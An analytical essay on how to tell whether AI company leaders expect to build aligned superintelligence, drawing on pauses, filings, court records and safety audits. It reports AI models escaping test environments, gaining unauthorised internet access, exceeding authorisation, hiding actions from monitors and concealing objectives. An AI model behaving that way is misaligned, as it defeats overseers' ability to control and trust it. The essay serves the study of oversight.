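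Some people build AI for money, fame or scientific curiosity, and they may not need even the five points. An outsider can infer little more from a leader's decision to build than that she either doesn't think her participation makes disaster much more likely or doesn't mind enough to stop.

### Whether others would build it anyway

Amodei makes a version of this argument for Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or places it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he repeated his claim that a careful company can lower the total risk by drawing its rivals into a "race to the top". This claim holds only if rivals would build equally dangerous AI about as soon without Anthropic, Anthropic makes them more careful, and its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

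There is good evidence that somebody else would build very capable AI if one company didn't. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Governments have shown little interest in stopping development. Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, but that does not slow development.

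Joe Benton left a safety team at Anthropic that month. According to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, he said many safety researchers he knows feel that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place, and that if it continues, they may help cause enormous harm.

How soon others would get there is less certain. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Anthropic's departure would leave OpenAI as the only leader, with less reason to hurry. The LessWrong commenter adds that Chinese companies have started to fall behind because American companies made distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) harder. Companies that depend on distillation would also slow down if they had fewer strong models to copy. Amodei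 thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own reasoning it isn't enough to argue that others would build the technology eventually.

The best evidence that Anthropic influences its rivals comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic (2026) says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require such frameworks. Mowshowitz credits the company with this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an otherwise critical post. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Amodei promised in September 2026 to let in embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would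 do the same.

Amodei also describes using recruitment to influence other companies. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, Amodei says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that a candidate may mention a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

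In these cases rivals copied documents and procedures, or at least took an interest in them. It is harder to tell whether this made anyone safer. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that its capability thresholds had not produced the agreement about risks it had hoped for, and that government action on safety had been slow.

The claim about speed has the least evidence. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, and adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues from this that if Anthropic can influence its rivals from second place, the extra influence from leading has to be worth the extra speed. He also argues that by racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, Anthropic pushes others to race too.

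Suppose the world would have a 25% chance of a good outcome without Anthropic, and that Anthropic's good example raises that by eight percentage points. If Anthropic also speeds up the race, and this lowers the chance by three points, the chance ends up at 30%. If it lowers the chance by ten points, the chance ends up at 23%, and the world would be better off without the company. Amodei says that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", but he doesn't estimate either effect, and both would be very hard to measure.

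Every company can also make this argument about itself. Each of five companies could be right that the world does slightly better if it stays in the race while the other four continue, and all five might still agree that the world would do much better if everybody slowed down. A leader who believes both things can, without contradiction, keep building while asking governments to restrain the whole industry, which is roughly how the LessWrong commenter describes Anthropic's position. So Amodei's call for a slowdown doesn't show that he is insincere or that he expects to fail.

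### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Conduct is better evidence of a leader's beliefs when a confident leader and a doubtful one would act differently. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026 looks like such a case, because the company gave up a promise to stop.

The original policy used "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. According to the old wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outran the company's ability to comply. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the most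 significant update to the policy so far.

Version 3.0 has no such pledge. It lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and separately a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and grade its own progress on them. It will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

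Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, it had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models became available before the longer laboratory trials had finished. Second, Anthropic blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it said that the safeguards for its highest levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action", citing a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

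Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Other critics say that employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people chose careers on that basis. Defenders answer that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Their reading of the policy is fair, but a pledge that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes difficult was never strong evidence of what the company would do.

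Competition explains the rewrite best. Anthropic kept demanding standards for the industry but relaxed what it would do alone, as a company afraid of falling behind would be expected to do. Regulation mattered mostly because it was absent, as Anthropic had hoped governments would impose such safeguards on everyone. Concern for reputation is a poor explanation, because abandoning a well-known promise is embarrassing. Investors may have mattered, since a pledge that could halt training would have been awkward in the share offering that followed, but there is no direct evidence of this.

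Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping the pledge suggest that its leaders had become less confident, not more, since they imply that meeting the highest standards alone looked harder than it had in 2023. However, the company's examples concern theft and misuse, so they are weak evidence of whether its leaders expect to align a superintelligence.

### The training pauses

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work.

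| Company | What stopped | When | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | A model had escaped a restricted environment | OpenAI restarted its largest planned run, which it had also held back, on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | From 20 September | A research model had gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
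| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks in summer | Models had entered outside systems during tests | Temporary suspension |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | From November | To raise its standard of security and alignment | Planned for January 2027 at the earliest |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of that pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date. For the September pause, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. This is probably a mistake for 20 September, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*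 reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped.

OpenAI gave fairly specific grounds for resuming in October. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown weaknesses. The company fixed these, improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down, and barred internet access during frontier training. It said it had found no way for agents to get online that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which doesn't rule out more difficult ways.

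METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

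All of these grounds concern containment. OpenAI claimed that it could more reliably stop its models from breaking out, not that they had become less inclined to do so. So the restart is evidence that its leaders thought they could contain the models they were then training, which is compatible with almost any view about aligning a superintelligence.

OpenAI had several reasons to pause in September. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so continuing as before would have hurt its reputation and might have led to lawsuits or new rules. Competition was a reason not to pause, and *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI called the pause costly.

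OpenAI used the pause to look for faults and repair them, which suggests that it really believed its containment was inadequate. The pause began five days after Altman said at Dreamforce that he was very confident the industry could develop AI safely. It lasted only 11 days, which suggests that OpenAI's leaders saw a fault that engineers could fix. They would probably have wanted more time if they had thought alignment was failing at a basic level. Competition probably also helps explain why OpenAI restarted so soon.

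Anthropic's pretraining delay is more interesting because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He also said that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. He called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

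Anthropic's explanation for the delay has varied, though. The prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, disclosed a delay of more than a month to improve protection against theft of its technology, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In his essay five weeks later, Amodei cited both the security of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the quality of the model's alignment. The newspaper may have left out part of the prospectus's explanation. But if theft was the main worry, the delay is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders think about alignment.

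Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another thought a fake pause would be too risky after such a public announcement, because an employee would probably expose it.

The delay may also have lost Anthropic little ground to its main rival, OpenAI, which paused twice for a total of about 25 days. Anthropic's delay was at least 42 days, but the companies' pauses affected different stages of training and so aren't directly comparable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks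 about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take about 26 weeks, or 32 with a six-week delay.

Some people read Amodei's September essay as marketing for the share offering. Alberto mentions this view but considers Amodei mostly honest, partly because he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any. The marketing theory explains the delay less well, because the essay announcing the delay came out 11 days after the shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% that day, so Amodei doesn't appear to have been defying his investors, though a single day's rise can have many causes.

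Those investors also have limited power over him. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Amodei and his six co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model, the founders can't easily say that shareholders outvoted them. As a public benefit corporation, the company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI.

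Anthropic still faces commercial pressure from investors and customers. Its prospectus says that releasing increasingly capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it won't slow frontier development alone. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's proposed speed limits, unless Anthropic expects them to apply to everyone. The six-week delay is a small exception to Mowshowitz's reading, because it didn't depend on other companies doing the same.

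Amodei seems to have thought that Anthropic's safeguards weren't yet good enough for its next model, and the delay probably reflects both that belief and the fairly small downsides of waiting at the time. Someone sure that the model would be safe would have had little reason to wait, and someone who considered alignment hopeless wouldn't have expected six weeks to help. So the delay fits a leader with conditional confidence about the next model. If training does begin in January, outsiders will learn much more if Anthropic also explains what standard it has met.

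### The shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays this account from the Wall Street Journal.

Competition can't explain OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, because the company had good reason to want a stronger product that autumn. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's newest model clearly the best available. Reputation, liability and ordinary product quality are plausible explanations. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts won't want one that exceeds its instructions, so even an executive who never thought about superintelligence might have withheld the model. The tests also gave OpenAI's leaders direct reason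 to believe the model was unsafe to release. We can't tell from the evidence which of these motives mattered, because each was a reason to withhold the model.

Still, the decision makes it more plausible that Altman is confident the industry will avoid disaster because he expects companies to hold back systems they can't make safe. OpenAI did this when it shelved the release, somewhat to its own disadvantage. The decision also shows that the company could not reliably align its newest model to its own standard, which fits Altman's admission that no laboratory has solved alignment.

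But a company sacrifices less by holding back a release than by halting research, because it can keep studying the shelved model or use what it learned to train the next one. Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to a "6.2 Astra" when he wrote about Anthropic's prospectus. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

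### Staff, compute and contracts

Leaders who considered alignment urgent and unsolved would probably devote substantial resources to it. This is difficult to check because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a current figure for the share of its staff or computing power that goes to alignment.

Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to showing how much a company spends on safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used it to estimate how the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving customers, and at least $5.93 billion, or about 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The company treats its computing power as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. The 66% includes work on making models more capable as well as safer, so it doesn't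 measure safety spending.

If 5% of that $5.93 billion had gone to alignment, for example, Anthropic would have spent about $300 million on it in six months. The company could truthfully call this one of the largest alignment budgets in the world, and critics would still be right that it was a twentieth of the total.

The best recent staffing figure covers how many people moved to alignment, not how many work on it in total. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment and related projects. That is roughly 2% of the about 5,300 employees it had at the end of September. The number working on alignment has doubled if it was 100 before, or grown by a fifth if it was 500. Amodei supplied the figure,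 and he may move people back once pretraining begins.

Older statements are vaguer. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but he was counting public information and campaigning for regulation as well as research. The reports that OpenAI shifted resources in August give no percentage. Its 2023 promise of 20% to the Superalignment team was hard to interpret and, by several accounts, was not kept.

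Even an audited share would be difficult to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could reasonably count the same team as alignment or as product development. A low share might mean that leaders think alignment is easy or that they think it is hopeless, since either belief gives them little reason to spend much on it. The heaviest spenders should be those who think that success is uncertain and that more work would substantially improve the odds. The staff moves at Anthropic suggest that its leaders are in this group, and Amodei says they are.

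Anthropic's long-term contracts suggest that its leaders don't expect to stop building AI for long, but reveal very little about how likely they think a catastrophe is. The company has promised to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing power, mostly whether or not it uses it. These commitments would make it much more expensive to keep Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible. But if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect the debt, so someone who put that risk at 40% could sign the same contracts as someone who put it at 1%. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the company's shares and bonds, which would also be worthless to their owners in that case.

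## How to check a claim about what a leader expects

People who write about AI often claim that a leader expects to build an aligned superintelligence, or secretly doubts it. A reader can find out in an hour or two whether the leader has said so. Working out what the leader believes is much harder, and the organisations that inspect AI companies offer limited help with this.

### Seven steps

1. Find the original words and the date on which the leader spoke them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, presents Amodei's 2023 odds of a catastrophe for civilisation as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Publication dates can mislead too, since Altman's remarks to Fortune on 11 September 2026 reached many readers in October.
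2. Identify the system the leader meant. "AI", "it" and "this" can refer to a chatbot, the next model or a superintelligence. If the leader could have been talking about the next model, count the statement as evidence about the next model only.
3. Classify the attitude as wanting, aiming, thinking possible, expecting on a condition or expecting outright. It helps to add "but we probably won't" to the sentence. "We are trying to build safe superintelligence, but we probably won't" is gloomy but consistent, so the original states an aim. "We will get it right, but we probably won't" is a contradiction, so the original is a forecast.
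4. List the conditions, including any in the sentences before and after. For each one, note who controls it and whether the leader has said how likely it is.
5. Look for later or contrary statements, especially to a different audience. If two statements seem to conflict, first look for a reasonable interpretation that makes both true. If there isn't one, give more weight to the statement that was less convenient for the speaker.
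6. Compare the statement with the company's plans and conduct. For each action, ask whether a leader who expected to fail would have done the same. If so, the action is no evidence either way.
7. State a verdict and how confident you are in it. Give separate answers on whether the leader has said it and whether the leader believes it, because the first is usually much easier to settle. "Unknown" is often the right verdict on the second.

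### What a false statement would cost the speaker

Some statements deserve more weight because the speaker would face serious consequences for lying. The table ranks the main kinds of source roughly by how severe those consequences would be.

| Source | What a false statement could cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for perjury, or an embarrassing cross-examination | Lawyers ask only about the matters in dispute |
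| Securities filing | Lawsuits from investors and action by regulators | The law punishes false reassurance much more than excessive gloom |
| Public prediction with a date | Visible failure when the date passes | Leaders seldom make one about alignment |
| Private message disclosed in court | The trust of the colleagues who received it | The writer may have been trying to persuade them |
| Signed essay | Some reputation, since critics will quote it for years | The writer has time to remove anything awkward |
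| Interview or conference appearance | Very little if the remark was vague | The audience often wants reassurance |
| Anonymous account of a leader's views | Nothing to the leader | Outsiders can't check the words or the context |

The ranking is only a starting point, because it also matters what the speaker could gain by lying. A private message ranks modestly in the table, but an executive writing to a close colleague may have little reason to mislead. An admission in an interview, such as Altman's that no lab had solved alignment, can also be better evidence than a page of a securities filing.

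An interviewer can ask a follow-up question and get an answer that no lawyer has seen. An essay gives the writer room to set out conditions properly, so its omissions are more informative. Amodei had room to give his odds in his essays on pacing and chose not to. When Altman leaves something out on stage, it may be only because nobody asked.

### Anthropic's prospectus

The month before Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026, the newsletter The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for the company to discuss, because such talk helped set it apart from competitors. A prospectus would be different, since the company's officers and directors would sign it and four of the largest banks would underwrite the offering. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word a risk factor about the end of civilisation.

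Anthropic worded its warning about advanced AI conditionally. It said the technology could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and operators did not apply enough safeguards and oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes a passage in which the company added that people inside it, as well as outside researchers, regulators and policymakers, had raised this concern. After describing its efforts to reduce the risks, the company wrote that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

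That last sentence is close to standard legal language, even though it sounds like an admission of doubt. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They have good legal reason to, because investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company hid but would struggle to sue over one it overstated. Suppose 95% of companies with confident leaders and 99% of companies with doubtful leaders would include such a sentence. Someone who started with a 50% probability that Anthropic's leaders are doubtful should then raise it to only about 51%.

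The length of the warnings is slightly more informative. Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages for risk factors, while SpaceX, which now owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. The difference could mean that Anthropic's leaders are more worried or that its lawyers are more cautious.

The specific passages are the most useful, because a standard list of business risks wouldn't contain them. Anthropic wrote that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, as Nolan reports. It also wrote that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". According to CBS News, it warned that its models could pass on flaws to later models that would be "difficult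 to detect or remediate". These are real weaknesses in automated alignment research. The passages show that Anthropic's leaders know about these problems, but they may still expect to solve them.

There was also commercial pressure to make the risks sound smaller. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. If he is right, the prospectus understates what some of its signatories fear. The lawyers' caution and the wish to sell shares probably offset each other to some extent, but nobody outside the company knows how much.

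A prospectus would be much better evidence if it contained a positive statement of belief. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court explained that when a company writes "we believe" in a registration statement, it also asserts that it holds the belief. If Anthropic had written "we believe that our first superintelligence will be aligned", investors could have sued on the grounds that its leaders didn't believe it. The sentences journalists picked out are warnings, which commit the company to much less.

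The criminal offence mentioned on the prospectus cover is claiming that regulators have approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus. It has nothing to do with whether the company's leaders have described their beliefs honestly.

The prospectus can also help test what leaders say elsewhere. On the day the shares began trading in November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Amodei meant only that the company will delay particular models, his promise is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic won't slow frontier development alone. Someone checking the promise should therefore look for delays to particular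 models and examine what the company had learned by the end of each delay.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its risk factors can't be compared yet. It filed a confidential draft on 22 May 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, or in early June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). SmartAsset says OpenAI must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, so the public may not see the prospectus until 2027 or later.

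### The record of Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He later sued the company, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. On 18 May 2026 the case failed before a California jury because he had sued too late, according to SmartAsset. The dispute made a lot of private correspondence public, but its outcome did not settle what any of them believed.

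In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If somebody was going to build it anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, and said that safety should be "a first-class requirement". So Altman was privately arguing that others would build AI anyway before OpenAI existed. He said what the laboratory should do, but he didn't say that he expected it to succeed.

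In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders about an article warning that publishing all AI research would help unscrupulous people build unsafe AI if AI improved very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build. He said it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The exchange shows that they took the danger seriously, but neither man gave odds.

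In September 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he and Brockman feared Musk might end up with absolute control of the technology. The founders were probably arguing about who would run the company and leaving aside whether anyone could control AGI. Their fear is therefore weak evidence that they expected somebody to be able to control it, even though a person could become a dictator through AGI only if it obeyed them.

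Musk made the bluntest forecast in December 2018, when he told OpenAI's leaders that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, the lab's chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." Although this forecast was about whether OpenAI would build AGI at all, it shows that leaders sometimes give each other stark odds in private, so there may be similar messages about alignment that no court has released.

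In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a memo to OpenAI's board in 2023 accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that he had believed the accusation. Sutskever took part in the attempt to remove Altman, and he said that much of his material came from Mira Murati. His testimony is a reason to give less weight to Altman's easy reassurances, but it isn't evidence of what Altman expects from alignment research.

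These records have three serious drawbacks. Most date from a time when OpenAI was small and superintelligence seemed remote. The writers also wanted things from each other. Altman was trying to persuade a rich man who feared AI to fund an AI laboratory, so he had a reason to stress safety whatever he believed. Finally, the lawsuit was about money, control and a charitable purpose, so the lawyers had little reason to look for messages about the odds of alignment.

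Another case might produce better evidence. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. Because the allegation includes the word "knowingly", what the leaders believed is part of the dispute. If the case gets far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, the plaintiffs would have good reason to ask for private estimates of risk.

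### A worked example

The claim "OpenAI's leaders expect OpenAI to produce aligned superintelligence", for example, doesn't match the wording of any statement discussed earlier. The nearest are Altman's remark at Dreamforce in September 2026 that "we will get it right" and the July 2023 announcement in which Sutskever and Leike called themselves optimistic. The claim also doesn't name the leaders. A sensible list is Altman, Brockman and Pachocki, along with Paul Christiano, who sits on the board.

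The statements concern different systems. Sutskever and Leike wrote about superintelligence. Altman talked about how the industry develops AI, without saying how capable it would be. In November he and Brockman wrote about a superintelligence that exceeds people by a limited amount.

The statements also express different attitudes. "We will get it right" is a forecast, because adding "but we probably won't" would contradict it, but it is about safety across the industry, not OpenAI's own superintelligence. The 2023 announcement expresses a conditional expectation, and the November post states a preference and some rules about when to proceed.

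The main conditions are that adequate safeguards are in place before each new capability threshold and that the industry changes how it behaves. None of the leaders has said how likely the industry is to meet them.

Contrary statements are easy to find, including Altman's that alignment is unsolved and OpenAI's about recursive self-improvement. Sutskever and Leike have left OpenAI. Christiano has warned about a permanent loss of control, so his expectation depends on research that hasn't happened yet.

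OpenAI's plans and conduct are consistent with more than one belief about whether it will produce aligned superintelligence. It has set a date for an automated researcher but no new date for alignment. Its pauses and its shelved model suggest that it will hold back unsafe systems. Doing so would make any superintelligence it builds more likely to be aligned, but would also make it less likely to build one at all.

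A checker can be about 95% confident that OpenAI's leaders have not publicly stated this expectation, but much less certain about whether they hold it. Altman may well hold it. He sounds confident in general, and in November he suggested that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. But to count as expecting it, he would have to put the chance that all three parts of the claim are true above 50%. A reasonable estimate of the probability that he does is perhaps 45%, and anything from 25% to 65% would be defensible. Whether Brockman and Pachocki expect it is unknown. The claim about all of them is therefore probably false, if only because it requires every one of them to agree.

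A better-supported sentence would be "Altman expects the AI industry to avoid catastrophe, and says OpenAI should build superintelligence only if people can stay in control of it." This is about 80% likely to be a fair account of his view.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is the best-known outside assessment of the companies. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered public material available up to 3 June, such as research papers, safety documents and test results, and added the answers to its survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using absolute standards, so every company could have failed. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

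One of the six areas is existential safety, which has four indicators. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades:

| Company | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C |
| Meta | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Independent reported that no company got higher than a D for existential safety in the previous edition, from December 2025. A move from D to D+ is too small to mean much when the grade is an average of a few experts' judgements.

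The panel judged the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". Some reviewers questioned the reliance on interpretability and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". Developers who detect a hidden aim still have to remove it, and trying to remove it may only teach the model to hide it better. This criticism is evidence about whether leaders' confidence is justified, but not about whether they are confident, since a chief executive could read the index and disagree with it.

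The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute also reports that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. These findings support the advice to compare words with conduct, but a gap between the two could come from insincerity, competition or disorganisation.

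The grades also rest largely on public information, as Axios notes, so a company that publishes little may get an F for work that outsiders can't see. The evidence ends before the incidents and training pauses of the summer and autumn. The institute is also a participant in this debate, since it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, although the graders came from outside the institute.

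### Embedded evaluators and safety cases

Embedded evaluators can see much more than the index's reviewers, including how a model is trained as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. The present arrangement is somewhat weaker, because a company that volunteered for evaluators can presumably ask them to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Amodei has asked governments to require the other companies to accept embedded evaluators too.

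Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. With permanent access, METR and Redwood Research could have gone back after the pilot review of OpenAI's internal system to check whether the company had fixed the weaknesses they found.

The evaluators' main job is to check that a company keeps its promises. They can also help judge whether confidence about current models is justified. They might learn what leaders really think, such as by attending meetings. But nobody has asked them to report on it, and they would probably lose the staff's trust if they reported it.

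A safety case is a more direct test of whether confidence is justified. If a developer claims that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, a reviewer can challenge any step in the argument. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Google DeepMind's 2025 plan describes two kinds of safety case for deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer argues in an inability case that the model isn't capable of the harm, and in a control case that safeguards would catch the model if it misbehaved.

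Neither kind of case requires the model to be aligned. A developer could write an excellent control case for a model it strongly suspected had bad aims, because the argument is about the safeguards. Inability cases will also stop working as models improve, since a superintelligence could do almost any of the harms in question. Developers of a superintelligence would need a case that its aims are good, or that people could control a system far more capable than themselves. Google DeepMind's plan leaves other kinds of case for more capable systems to future work.

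A sound safety case could justify releasing a model without giving good reason to expect aligned superintelligence. It would also be weak evidence of what a leader believes, unless the leader personally signed it and would suffer if it proved false.

| Check | Does a leader hold the belief? | Is the belief justified? | Does the company keep its promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Doesn't test this | Partly, from mostly public evidence | Partly |
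| Embedded evaluators | Only by accident | Partly, for current models | Yes, this is their main job |
| Safety cases | Weakly, if a leader signs one | Yes, for the system and use they cover | Only where the company promised to write one |

### Questions that would make a belief testable

None of these checks asks leaders what they expect. An interviewer, a legislator or a shareholder could do so with a few precise questions:

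- What is the probability that your company builds a system that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field, and by what year?
- If it does, what is the probability that the first such system is aligned when you finish it, and that its successors are still aligned five years later?
- How much of that confidence comes from expecting the research to succeed, and how much from expecting to stop if it doesn't?
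- What result in the next twelve months would lower your figure by at least ten percentage points?
- At what figure would your company stop, and whose estimate would count?
- What figure would your head of alignment research give?

The question about the research and stopping separates two kinds of confidence that Altman's remarks combine. The question about whose estimate counts closes a loophole, because a leader who judges alone can always keep the estimate just above the stopping figure. That figure may also depend on rivals, so it would be fair to let leaders give two answers, one assuming their competitors continue and one assuming their competitors also stop.

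The answers can be checked against each other. Suppose a leader puts the chance of alignment at 80%. She says she would drop to 50% if auditors found hidden aims in the company's next model, and rise to 85% if they searched thoroughly and found none. Her present figure should be the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

80 = 50q + 85(1 − q), so q = 5/35, or about 14%

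Her answers imply about a one in seven chance that the auditors will find hidden aims. If she also says that such a discovery is almost unthinkable, at least one of her answers is wrong.

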